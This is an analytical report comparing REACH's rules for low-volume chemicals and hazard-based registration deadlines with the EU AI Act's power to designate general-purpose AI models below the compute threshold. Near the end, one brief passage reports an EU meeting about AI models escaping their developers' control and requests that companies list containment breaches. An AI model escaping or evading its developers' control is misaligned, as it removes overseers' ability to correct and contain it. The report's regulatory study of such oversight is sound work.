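The second study predicted that more than 100 substances in the band would have unrecognised CMR properties. By 2019, companies had registered 85 CMRs only in that band, but these can't confirm the prediction because their registrants had already classified them as CMRs.

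### Why so few companies used the relief

The breadth of the Annex III criteria may explain only part of this pattern. ECHA's inventory of substances likely to meet them was less than half as long as the pre-registration list, and even the more inclusive Danish list covered only about 70% of the substances screened.

If 5,000 of the 6,000 substances were phase-in and 70% of those met the criteria, 1,500 would have been eligible for the relief, almost six times as many as used it. The real proportion may be higher than 70%, since registered substances probably have more uses than the average inventory entry, but it would have to be about 95% to explain the low use by itself.

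Some companies with eligible substances therefore probably submitted full data anyway. They had a financial reason to do so, because Article 74(2) of REACH waives the registration fee for a company registering 1 to 10 tonnes if its dossier contains all the information in Annex VII. In 2006, the Council had called for this kind of incentive to submit data voluntarily. The waiver also applies to companies that are required to submit the full data set.

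The waiver probably didn't persuade many companies by itself. Fees rise with volume, so it removes only the lowest fee on the scale, and smaller firms would have paid even less. It could still be decisive when the reduced data set saved little on tests.

Each company's saving depends on how many companies share the cost. Registrations for the 2018 deadline averaged three per substance. If three companies split Malta's estimated saving equally, each would save €2,000 to €2,500 by using the relief. But they would have to pay the registration fee, search for signs of hazard, interpret (Q)SAR results and document their reasoning. An inspector might later reject that reasoning, and they would then have to pay for the tests too.

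The average covers a wide range, though. Ethanol had 214 registrations in this round, while the only registrant of an obscure dye would keep the whole saving. Cost sharing can't explain why so few sole registrants used the relief.

Existing data explain some of the remaining cases. A company that already has all the Annex VII results must submit them, so the relief saves it nothing. Others can buy access to a co-registrant's studies. Over the three deadlines, the number of registrations came close to the forecast but the number of substances fell 28% short, so more companies than expected could share the costs for each substance. These totals cover every tonnage band, and the pattern may not hold for the lowest one.

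ECHA's *General Report 2017* (2018) describes a survey in which many small firms struggled to pay for access to shared studies. In December 2017, less than six months before the deadline, the Directors' Contact Group, which brings together ECHA, the Commission and industry associations, recommended that companies in the lowest band look into submitting only physicochemical data. The timing suggests that some firms either didn't know about the option or hadn't seriously considered it, and some had probably already paid for tests by then.

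Some companies were still waiting for data when the deadline arrived. ECHA received 638 applications for extra time because information required by Annex VII or VIII wasn't ready, and it accepted 562 of them. Some of these applicants may have been able to use the relief, but others were registering at 10 to 100 tonnes, where it isn't available.

The mix of registrants also mattered. Negotiators had designed the relief largely for small firms, but large companies submitted 84% of the registrations for the 2018 deadline. A saving of a few thousand euros means less to a large company, which is also more likely to have toxicologists and old test results.

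Some small firms may have left the market instead. In ECHA's survey, companies reported cutting the number of substances they handled or considering whether to keep their volumes below one tonne. ECHA had warned in 2016 that some phase-in substances might never be registered, which could disrupt supply chains. ECHA had heard of no disruption by the time it published its report on 2018, so any substances that disappeared were probably not critical to many customers.

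Withdrawals are a weak explanation for the low share, because the relief made eligible substances cheaper to keep. If companies had understood the relief, they should have withdrawn substances that needed full data more often than eligible ones, which would have raised the share with reduced data. Withdrawals could lower the share only if companies gave up eligible substances because they didn't know about the relief or found it too hard to use.

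Broad criteria and a small net saving are the most convincing explanations, but the published totals can't show how much each contributed.

### How to tell the explanations apart

ECHA could narrow this down with information it already has. The data set it gave the Commission listed each substance's tonnage bands, registration dates, registrants and hazard classifications. Someone would need to add whether each substance was phase-in, whether it was on the Annex III inventory, and when laboratories carried out the toxicity studies in its dossier. For phase-in substances registered only in the lowest band, the results would point in different directions:

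- If most were on the inventory, the breadth of the criteria would be the main reason.
- If many were not on the inventory but had new tests from 2016 to 2018, companies probably found testing easier or cheaper than claiming the relief.
- If many were not on the inventory and had only older tests, the data already existed and the relief had little to offer.

A researcher would also have to check a sample of unlisted substances for uses and signs of hazard, because these can still meet the criteria.

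Comparing companies of different sizes could help isolate the effect of the fee waiver. If the waiver was decisive, large companies, which pay the highest fees, should have used the relief less often than small ones with similar substances. But large companies also tend to have more data, so the comparison would need to allow for that.

Registration data can't show why a substance is missing from the register. To measure withdrawals, somebody would have to ask companies that pre-registered a low-volume substance but never registered it. Many would say they had pre-registered only as a precaution, and the useful answers would come from those that had been selling the substance.

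### Checks on companies' reasoning

ECHA began manual completeness checks in 2016. In its report for 2017, ECHA says it examined about a third of incoming dossiers manually and found about one in five of these incomplete. Of 2,182 dossiers checked manually for substance identity, 589 failed, and of 2,690 checked for companies' reasons for omitting required data, 425 failed. ECHA gives no separate figure for Annex III justifications. Companies successfully updated 95% of incomplete registrations in time.

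Compliance checks go further and examine whether the information meets the legal requirements. By the end of 2017, ECHA had checked 1,350 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes and found at least one failure in 69% of them, according to its *Evaluation under REACH* (2018). It had also checked 430 dossiers at 100 to 1,000 tonnes and found at least one failure in 77%. ECHA had selected dossiers it suspected of having gaps, so these rates don't describe registrations in general, but they show that a dossier can pass the completeness check and still not meet the legal requirements.

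There appears to be no published figure for how many Annex III justifications ECHA has checked or rejected. Although REACH gives priority to low-volume dossiers with reduced data, ECHA has concentrated its compliance checks on substances above 100 tonnes, where it expects to find more important gaps. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but the low-volume group is small enough to check in full. ECHA completed 222 compliance checks in 2017. At that rate, checking these 256 dossiers would take a little over a year, and probably less because they contain so little data.

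The split from the end of 2019 also appears to be the latest available. Cefic's *Action 5 Avoid additional requirements for polymers develop a holistic strategy first* (2025), a paper from the European chemical industry's trade association, gives the number of substances registered at all tonnages as 23,000. ECHA counted 22,059 at the end of 2018. The total grew by only about 4% in more than six years, so new registrations are unlikely to have made the reduced data set common.

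## The 2010 deadline for classified hazards

Annex III determines how much companies must report about a low-volume substance, while Article 23 set the deadline for reporting it. According to the text on the UK's official legislation website, Article 23 suspended the registration duty for phase-in substances until 1 December 2010, 1 June 2013 or 1 June 2018, so the last day to register was the day before whichever date applied.

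| Last day to register | Hazard | Tonnes a year per company |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | Any or none | 1,000 or more |
| 30 November 2010 | CMR in the old categories 1 or 2 | 1 or more |
| 30 November 2010 | Very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects (R50/53) | 100 or more |
| 31 May 2013 | Any or none | 100 or more |
| 31 May 2018 | Any or none | 1 or more |

If more than one deadline applied to a company's substance, the earliest counted. A company with 150 tonnes normally had until 2013, but only until 2010 if the substance was classified R50/53. Negotiators had added that classification as a rough proxy for PBTs and vPvBs. The tonnage conditions cover any company that reached the stated volume "at least once after 1 June 2007". Under that wording, a company that had once passed 1,000 tonnes couldn't regain a later deadline by reducing its volume.

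### Pre-registration

A company could use these dates only if it had pre-registered. Under Article 28, it had to do this between 1 June and 1 December 2008 by sending ECHA its contact details, its tonnage band, the substance's name and the deadline it expected to meet. A company that didn't pre-register lost the extra time and had to register before it could go on making or importing the substance.

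A company that first made or imported a tonne of a phase-in substance after the initial window closed could still pre-register within six months, provided at least a year remained before the relevant deadline. For a listed carcinogen, this option ended in November 2009. ECHA received 37,960 late pre-registrations in 2009 and only 490 registrations, so most companies were evidently using the extra time.

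Pre-registration also put companies with the same substance in touch, so that they could share data and settle differences over its classification. But the pre-registration notice didn't have to include the company's own classification. Each company worked out its own deadline, and ECHA couldn't tell from the notice alone whether a company had overlooked a hazard.

### Two importers with 3 tonnes each

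Suppose one company imports 3 tonnes a year of a substance that the EU has classified as a category 2 carcinogen, which means a presumed carcinogen in the old numbering. Another imports 3 tonnes a year of an unclassified solvent. Both are phase-in substances, and both companies pre-register in 2008.

The carcinogen's importer must register by 30 November 2010 or stop importing. The solvent's importer has until 31 May 2018, seven and a half years longer, and can import more than 22 tonnes in the meantime without registering.

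The earlier deadline doesn't add anything to the carcinogen's dossier. Its importer must submit the full data set, but would have to do the same in 2018, because a presumed carcinogen meets the severe-hazard test in Annex III. If the solvent's importer can submit the reduced data set, that is also because of Annex III. At 3 tonnes, neither company has to supply a chemical safety report or the longer toxicity studies required in higher tonnage bands.

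The early registration would add little information about cancer, since the full data set contains no cancer study and the EU had already classified the substance. It would be useful mainly because authorities would learn who supplies the carcinogen, in what quantities and for which uses. The importer would also have to decide in 2010 whether importing 3 tonnes justified the cost of a dossier.

### Why lawmakers used classification

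Article 23 gives no reason for relying on classification rather than suspicion, but there is a strong practical one. Importers and inspectors could look up a substance within minutes in Directive 67/548/EEC's official list of classified substances, which the EU later carried over into CLP.

Basing the deadline on predictions would have made it much less certain. Even good models can disagree about the same molecule, so two importers of the same dye ingredient might have reached opposite conclusions about whether they could still sell it. A mistake would also have been more serious than under Annex III, where a company that wrongly claims the reduced data set has to supply more tests. A company that wrongly assumed it had until 2018 would have been importing illegally from December 2010.

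Basing the deadline on model predictions could also have brought thousands more substances into the first round, which would have defeated the purpose of spreading registrations over a decade. The official list named about 1,100 individual CMRs in the two higher categories, while the Danish models described earlier predicted 5,742 mutagens alone, many of them probably false alarms.

The drawback of this certainty was that Article 23 did not cover hazards that nobody had identified. The maker of the hypothetical mineral filler would have had to register in 2010, while the importer of the far riskier additive would have had until 2018 because nobody had tested or classified the additive.

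Companies also had a reason not to classify. Article 23 covers substances classified "in accordance with" the Directive, which required suppliers to use available data to classify dangerous substances themselves if they weren't on the official list. A company that concluded from an old study that its unlisted substance was a presumed carcinogen could therefore bring its own deadline forward by more than seven years, while a competitor that never looked for the study kept the later date.

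This incentive was limited because official classifications bound every supplier, and above 1,000 tonnes the 2010 deadline applied regardless of classification. The incentive was strongest for companies with less than 100 tonnes of an unlisted substance, but those companies were also the least likely to have a toxicologist who would notice the problem.

### What arrived by the deadline

According to ECHA's *General Report 2010* (2011), the agency had planned to process up to 75,000 dossiers in 2010. It received about 25,000, including updates and registrations of new substances. They covered almost 4,300 substances, of which about 3,400 were phase-in substances due by the 30 November deadline. Companies marked 20,723 of the dossiers as due by that date.

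ECHA (2010) reported in its December newsletter that nearly 400 of the registered substances were CMRs and more than 150 were very toxic to aquatic organisms. CMRs were thus roughly one in eight of the 3,400 registered substances.

Most of them may have been high-volume chemicals that were due in 2010 anyway. ECHA doesn't give the number of CMRs that companies registered only at low tonnage, but it does break down the registrations due by the deadline. These figures exclude intermediates, which have their own registration types:

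| Tonnes a year | Share of registrations due in 2010 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4% |
| 10 to 100 | 2% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4% |
| 1,000 or more | 90% |

ECHA accepted 17,174 such dossiers for processing, so about 1,000 were for less than 100 tonnes. Only the CMR rule applied the 2010 deadline to volumes that small, so nearly all of these low-volume dossiers should concern CMRs, although some companies may have registered early by choice or chosen the wrong deadline on the form. Several dossiers can cover the same substance, so the number of low-volume CMRs must have been much smaller.

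The table also suggests that at most about 10% of the registrations made in 2010 were due to a hazard classification, because companies with 1,000 tonnes or more had to register then whatever the hazard. Article 23 mainly set deadlines by tonnage, with earlier ones for a small group of substances with known hazards.

Chemistry World reported that companies had registered 3,400 phase-in substances, 28% fewer than the 4,700 ECHA had forecast. ECHA (2011) later found that about 1,500 substances identified for registration in a spring 2010 survey had not been registered by the deadline. It obtained explanations for more than 1,200 of them, but not for the rest.

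The dossiers that did arrive often had gaps. ECHA completed 70 compliance checks in 2010, mostly on dossiers submitted before the final rush. It issued 12 formal decisions and 33 letters pointing out quality problems, and took no action on the other 25. *Chemeurope*'s notice *ECHA Publishes the Evaluation Report 2011* reports that ECHA completed 146 checks in 2011 and asked for more information in 134 of them, or 92%. ECHA picked some of these dossiers because it suspected problems, so the rate for all dossiers was probably lower. Neither year's results separate CMRs or low-volume substances from the rest.

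### Whether companies avoided classifying

A company that avoided the 2010 deadline by not classifying its substance would be hard to detect from the registration database alone. But CLP required companies to notify ECHA of their classification of every hazardous substance they sold, at any tonnage, with a first deadline of 3 January 2011. ECHA could compare these notifications with the registrations and the official list.

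An initial comparison by ECHA (2012) found that companies had registered or notified about 60% of the 1,100 listed CMRs. To explain the other 40%, ECHA suggested that some are so rare that they are unlikely to be on the market, and that companies had replaced others with safer substances.

ECHA's more detailed *2014 CMR Report* (2015) included suspected CMRs and whole groups of substances, totalling 1,312 list entries. Companies had notified substances under 880 of these entries and registered substances under 521. That leaves 359 entries covering substances that companies were supplying, or had supplied, without any registration. Supply below one tonne would explain many of them, and registration of suspected CMRs at low volumes wasn't due until 2018. Some could be substances whose suppliers missed the 2010 deadline.

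Companies that registered almost always followed the official list. ECHA found only 60 registrations with a weaker CMR classification than the list required, and 48 of them concerned a single group entry for lead compounds. A group entry is easy to miss because it doesn't name each substance it covers, so these look more like oversights than evasion. But the comparison left out companies that hadn't registered, and ECHA acknowledged that some companies with 1 to 100 tonnes may not have recognised their substances as listed CMRs and may therefore have missed the 2010 deadline.

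Even a large number of missing classifications can be due to clerical error. Of 1,136 notifications for nickel diacetate, 1,005 lacked the correct CMR classification. All 1,005 had the right hazard statements in the labelling section, so the companies apparently knew about the hazard but filled in the form wrongly.

For substances without an official CMR classification, companies had more freedom and the evidence is harder to interpret. ECHA found 5,675 substances for which at least one company's CMR classification was stricter than the official one or had no official equivalent. Companies had registered 1,169 of these, and for 707 at least one registrant had used the stricter classification. For the other 462, another supplier considered the substance a CMR but no registrant did.

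Either avoidance or honest disagreement could produce that pattern. The figures include suspected CMRs, which never triggered the early deadline, and notifications don't include the data behind them, so the stricter company may have been wrong. The 707 also show that many registrants were willing to go beyond the official list. FoBiG's *Impact of REACH on classification for human health hazards* (2014) describes a comparison of 142 substances with very high production volumes, in which a substantial number likewise had stricter classifications in their dossiers than on the list. But makers of these substances had to register in 2010 anyway, so they couldn't gain time by leaving out a hazard.

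ECHA's *Forum pilot project on CMRs and Skin Sensitisers* (2016) reports that inspectors in five countries examined eight dossiers that appeared to lack a mandatory classification for CMR properties or skin allergy, and found four in breach. The companies blamed an accidental error, a faulty analysis, unclear information about an impurity and an update filed too early. None of these explanations suggests that a company was trying to gain time, though a company that had done so would be unlikely to tell an inspector. The eight dossiers also came from companies that had already registered, so they are a poor sample for finding companies that did not register.

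There is better evidence that companies avoided costs by changing their volumes. CIRS (2010), a consultancy that registers substances for non-EU producers, reported that only 5% to 10% of Chinese companies had registered before the deadline. It said many had moved to a lower tonnage band, postponed registration or stopped exporting to the EU because access to other companies' data cost too much. Reducing volume is legal and easy to document, whereas ignoring evidence of a hazard is illegal.

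On this evidence, some small suppliers probably missed the deadline because they didn't know their substances were CMRs, and nobody has shown that companies avoided classification on purpose. The data the Commission used for its 2020 review could support a better test, because they include registration dates. For the CMRs that companies first registered at low tonnage around 2018, a researcher could check whether convincing evidence of the hazard was already available in 2010.

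### The same design in UK REACH

After leaving the EU, the UK copied much of REACH into its own law, UK REACH, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales. British companies' existing EU registrations remained valid under it, but the companies must eventually submit the supporting data to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator. The deadlines follow the pattern of Article 23. The most recent change, *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026*, came into force on 6 August 2026.

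| Substances | Original deadline | After the 2023 extension | In force now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more; CMRs from 1 tonne; substances very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes; substances on the candidate list by 27 October 2027 | 2023 | 2026 | 27 October 2029 |
| 100 tonnes or more; substances added to the candidate list in the following year | 2025 | 2028 | 27 October 2030 |
| 1 tonne or more | 2027 | 2030 | 27 October 2031 |

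The candidate list names substances of very high concern that the government may later make subject to authorisation. Using it as a trigger covers more hazards than the EU design, because the list can include PBTs, vPvBs and other serious hazards as well as CMRs. It also lets regulators bring forward the deadline for a substance whose hazard they identify during the transition. A company whose substance joins the list by a cut-off date still has at least two years to prepare. After October 2028, a new listing no longer changes the deadline.

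The dates in the "original" column already reflected an earlier postponement. UK law first gave companies a single two-year period, but in 2020 the government replaced it with three staged deadlines after companies said they needed longer to obtain the data. The 2023 extension had a similar cause. Emma Hardy, the environment minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that buying the data, usually from former EU partners, would have been very expensive (Hansard's *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026)). The extension was also meant to give the government time to design a cheaper system that required less data.

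That system wasn't ready by 2026, so the government moved the dates again. Defra, the environment department, said in its *Consultation on Extending the UK REACH Transitional Registration Submission Deadlines* that it could no longer change the law before the October 2026 deadline and still give companies time to adapt. Without a postponement, companies would have had to pay for data that the government was about to stop requiring. Hardy put the cost of the existing requirements at £2 billion and said the new system should cut companies' one-off costs by about 70%.

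The 2026 change gave the most hazardous substances the longest delay, three years, compared with one year for ordinary low-volume substances. The deadline for a CMR at 3 tonnes had been four years earlier than for an unclassified solvent at the same tonnage, and is now two years earlier. Defra had also consulted on dates in April 2029, 2031 and 2033, which would have kept the four-year gap, but it preferred the shorter timetable.

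The delay matters less than it would have in the EU in 2010, because most of these substances already have EU registrations and established safety measures, as the Labour MP Andrew Cooper pointed out in the same debate. HSE must still wait for the data it needs to check those measures itself. Its deadline for checking a fifth of the first group's dossiers has moved from 2027 to October 2030.

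## How the EU AI Act designates models below its compute threshold

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, includes a power that resembles the REACH hazard triggers. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable AI models, which it identifies mainly by how much computation went into training them. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

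The power to designate covers only general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

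Unlike REACH's one-tonne floor, this test is not a strict minimum, so a smaller model with exceptionally broad abilities can still count as general-purpose. Narrow models are excluded whatever their size, and one of the Commission's examples is a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A program that could only design proteins would presumably also fall outside the Commission's power to designate, even if some of its designs were dangerous.

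### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread through the many products built on one model.

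Computation, like tonnage, is a practical measure because the company already has the figure or can easily estimate it. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the preamble, describes computation as one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act entered into force. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that the proxy is imperfect.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

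If a provider's model crosses the compute threshold and the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may be fined.

### Designation below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a language model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb:

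> 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a model is trained with about a quarter of the threshold compute but is as good at breaking into computer systems as the leading models.

On one reading of Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities already counts as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, because exceeding the threshold is only one way to show those capabilities. But the Commission's guidelines tie the duty to notify to computation, and when the Commission issued them, it had not yet specified any tests that measured capability directly. The model's provider would have no reason to contact the Commission, so in practice the model would not be treated as posing systemic risk until the Commission acted.

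The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51.

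The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs how the panel works. Members can start preparing an alert at any time without a request, but a majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of the 60 members, must approve it. A third of the panel must support any request for unpublished information from a provider. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it.

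After an alert, the Commission can request documents, evaluate the model or do nothing further, but it does not have to designate the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how providers must give evaluators access to a model.

### The Annex XIII criteria

Before designating a model, the Commission must consider seven criteria. *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces them from Annex XIII. The right-hand column applies them to the invented model, with made-up user numbers.

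| Criterion | The invented model |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 30 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 15 trillion tokens |
| (c) Training computation, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Text and computer code |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Equals the leading models at hacking |
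| (f) Reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users | 2,000 business users |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | 50,000 |

Annex XIII does not weight its criteria or set a passing score. Three of the criteria largely repeat the compute threshold, since computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. A model below the threshold will usually look unremarkable on all three unless its data are unusually good, so the case for designating it must rest mostly on what it can do and who uses it. The European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

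The Act doesn't clearly settle whether a model like the invented one has to match the leading models in general or only in one dangerous field. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, but doesn't say how many capabilities must match. Several items under criterion (e), such as the range of tasks, favour the broader reading. But the purpose of the designation power favours the narrower one, because a model that can help an attacker break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if it performs poorly at unrelated tasks.

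It is also unclear whether wide use is enough for designation. Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and Recital 111 likewise treats reach as a separate ground. That wording could let the Commission designate a mediocre model that half of Europe's businesses rely on. The provider could reply that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model doesn't have. Passing 10,000 business users wouldn't resolve this, since it creates a presumption only about market impact, which is one of seven criteria.

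### Contesting a designation

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under these criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. The provider must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

A provider that just thinks the Commission's decision was wrong can't use this procedure, because its reasons wouldn't be new. It would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts, as any company can when the Commission addresses a decision to it. The provider should have a chance to comment before the Commission decides. In its guidelines, the Commission promises a draft decision and access to the file only to providers above the threshold whose arguments it plans to reject. But it bases this promise on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which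 protects anyone facing an adverse individual decision.

Progress elsewhere in the industry could supply the new reasons. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve. If the leading models in 2028 are far better at hacking than the hypothetical model, its provider could argue that it is no longer among the most advanced, even though it can still break into the same systems.

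REACH has no equivalent moving standard, since a carcinogen remains a carcinogen even if chemists discover worse ones. A moving standard makes some sense for hacking, because defenders can use the newer models too, but much less for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because better models elsewhere don't protect the victims.

### What a designated model's provider owes

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the first two of these duties. Designation ends that exemption and adds four further duties:

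- evaluating the model
- assessing and reducing systemic risks
- tracking and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its hardware against cyberattack

The provider of a designated model has the same duties as one whose model is above 10^25 FLOP, and must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. These duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, though that would do little about an open-source model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

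### How designation differs from Annex III

Designation differs from Annex III, the REACH rule for low-volume substances with signs of hazard, at almost every step.

| | REACH Annex III | AI Act designation |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | An indication of hazard, which can be a single model prediction | A Commission finding that capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
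| Who must act first | The company, before it registers | The Commission, with or without an alert from the panel |
| Who carries the burden | The company, once there is a sign of hazard | The Commission until it designates the model, then the provider if it wants a reassessment |
| How reach counts | Dispersive use is essential for milder hazards and irrelevant for severe ones | Business users and end-users are two of seven criteria |
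| What the company then owes | The full data set, but no safety report | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Way out | Better evidence that the substance meets neither test | Reassessment after six months, for new reasons |

The biggest practical difference is that REACH requires the company to act first. Annex III applies whether or not ECHA knows about the substance, and a company that ignores signs of hazard breaks the law. A company with a model at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP has no comparable duty to look for dangerous capabilities or to tell anyone about them. If the AI Office and the panel both overlook the model, it will not be designated.

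Leaving the first step to officials is easier to defend for AI than it would have been for chemicals. The lowest tonnage band held far too many substances for an agency to examine one by one. Surely far fewer models come close to the leaders with a quarter of the computation. A Commission decision also gives the provider a clear date and written reasons, whereas a small importer under REACH must work out for itself what counts as an indication of hazard.

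The Commission may lack the evidence it needs to designate a model below the threshold, because much of that evidence, such as the results of hacking tests, may exist only inside the company that developed the model. The model is more likely to be designated if the company runs such tests and publishes alarming results than if it never tests. Annex III of REACH similarly discourages testing, although registrants must at least submit the results they already have.

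Under Annex III of REACH, a company can often tell whether a use is widespread without counting users, whereas the AI Act's presumption about a model's reach requires a count of registered business users established in the EU. Counting them is fairly easy for a company that sells access through accounts. But an open-source model that people download anonymously might have very few registered users even if many businesses run it, so the Commission would have to establish its reach in some other way.

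Under REACH, a company that uses a mildly hazardous substance in closed equipment can be exempt from submitting the full data set, but safeguards don't keep a model out of the AI Act's systemic-risk class. The Commission says in its guidelines that a provider above the threshold can't avoid classification by citing measures that reduce the risk, because the risk still needs continuous assessment. The Annex XIII criteria don't mention safeguards either, so the same should apply below the threshold. This is sensible for software, since users may find a way around a safeguard within days.

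REACH's Annex III only adds some basic tests, whereas designation under the AI Act moves a provider straight into the highest tier, with duties to control the risk as well as describe it. A false alarm therefore burdens a provider much more under the AI Act, and the Commission has good reason to want firmer evidence than reddened skin in a worker or one positive (Q)SAR result.

The information request may be the AI Act's closest match to what regulators obtain through Annex III of REACH. After an alert, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and test results without first deciding that its model has systemic risk, but someone must already suspect that particular model.

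California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, doesn't let regulators designate individual models as the Commission can. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and imposes its heaviest duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The invented model would fall outside the law's rules for frontier developers regardless of its hacking ability. A state department reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes.

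### The record to December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold. It must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a designation should eventually become public. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which covers a meeting of member states' representatives on 18 November, mentions no designation. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's meeting five days later, mentions neither a designation nor a qualified alert. Both are short news items that may leave things out, but they would probably have mentioned the first use of this power.

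The Commission has had little time to designate models this way. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission appointed the scientific panel only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for most of the first year.

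Designation also seems to have been a low priority for the Commission. In February, the news service MLex published *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi 2026), which reported that an internal Commission document had "de-prioritized" several implementing rules, including the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still designate models, because the Annex XIII criteria are already law, but providers will probably wait longer to learn how it would weigh them.

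Enforcement began with the providers the AI Office already knew about. On 24 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Those with systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU.

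The panel then turned much of its attention to incidents at the largest companies. The European Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. The panel later contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Office asked both companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment. Both train models using far more than 10^25 FLOP, so none of this tested the power to designate smaller ones. At the November meeting, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and weapons.

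Staffing is another constraint. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. With so few staff, it is reasonable to start with the most powerful models, but this leaves the office less time to look for an unusually capable model from a company it has never dealt with.

The power to designate models could matter more if the Commission raises the threshold, which it can do without new legislation. According to commentary on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, part of the industry code of practice was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would keep the group small, but a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then lose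 its automatic classification. If that model were still among the most capable, the Commission would have to identify it and justify designating it.

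## Whether dangerous capability can be suspected before full evaluation

An AI rule modelled on Annex III of REACH would need evidence, available before a full evaluation, that a model below the compute threshold may be dangerous. Such evidence predicts hacking capability fairly well but biological weapons capability poorly. Nobody appears to have published the sensitivity and specificity of any AI warning sign measured against full evaluations, as toxicologists have for (Q)SAR models.

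### Capable models below the threshold

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability. The table lists ECI scores as of May 2026 beside Epoch AI's estimates of training computation.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
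| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched GPT-4.5 with less than a hundredth of the computation. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with about 1.2% of the computation, although Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. All four Chinese models in the table are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

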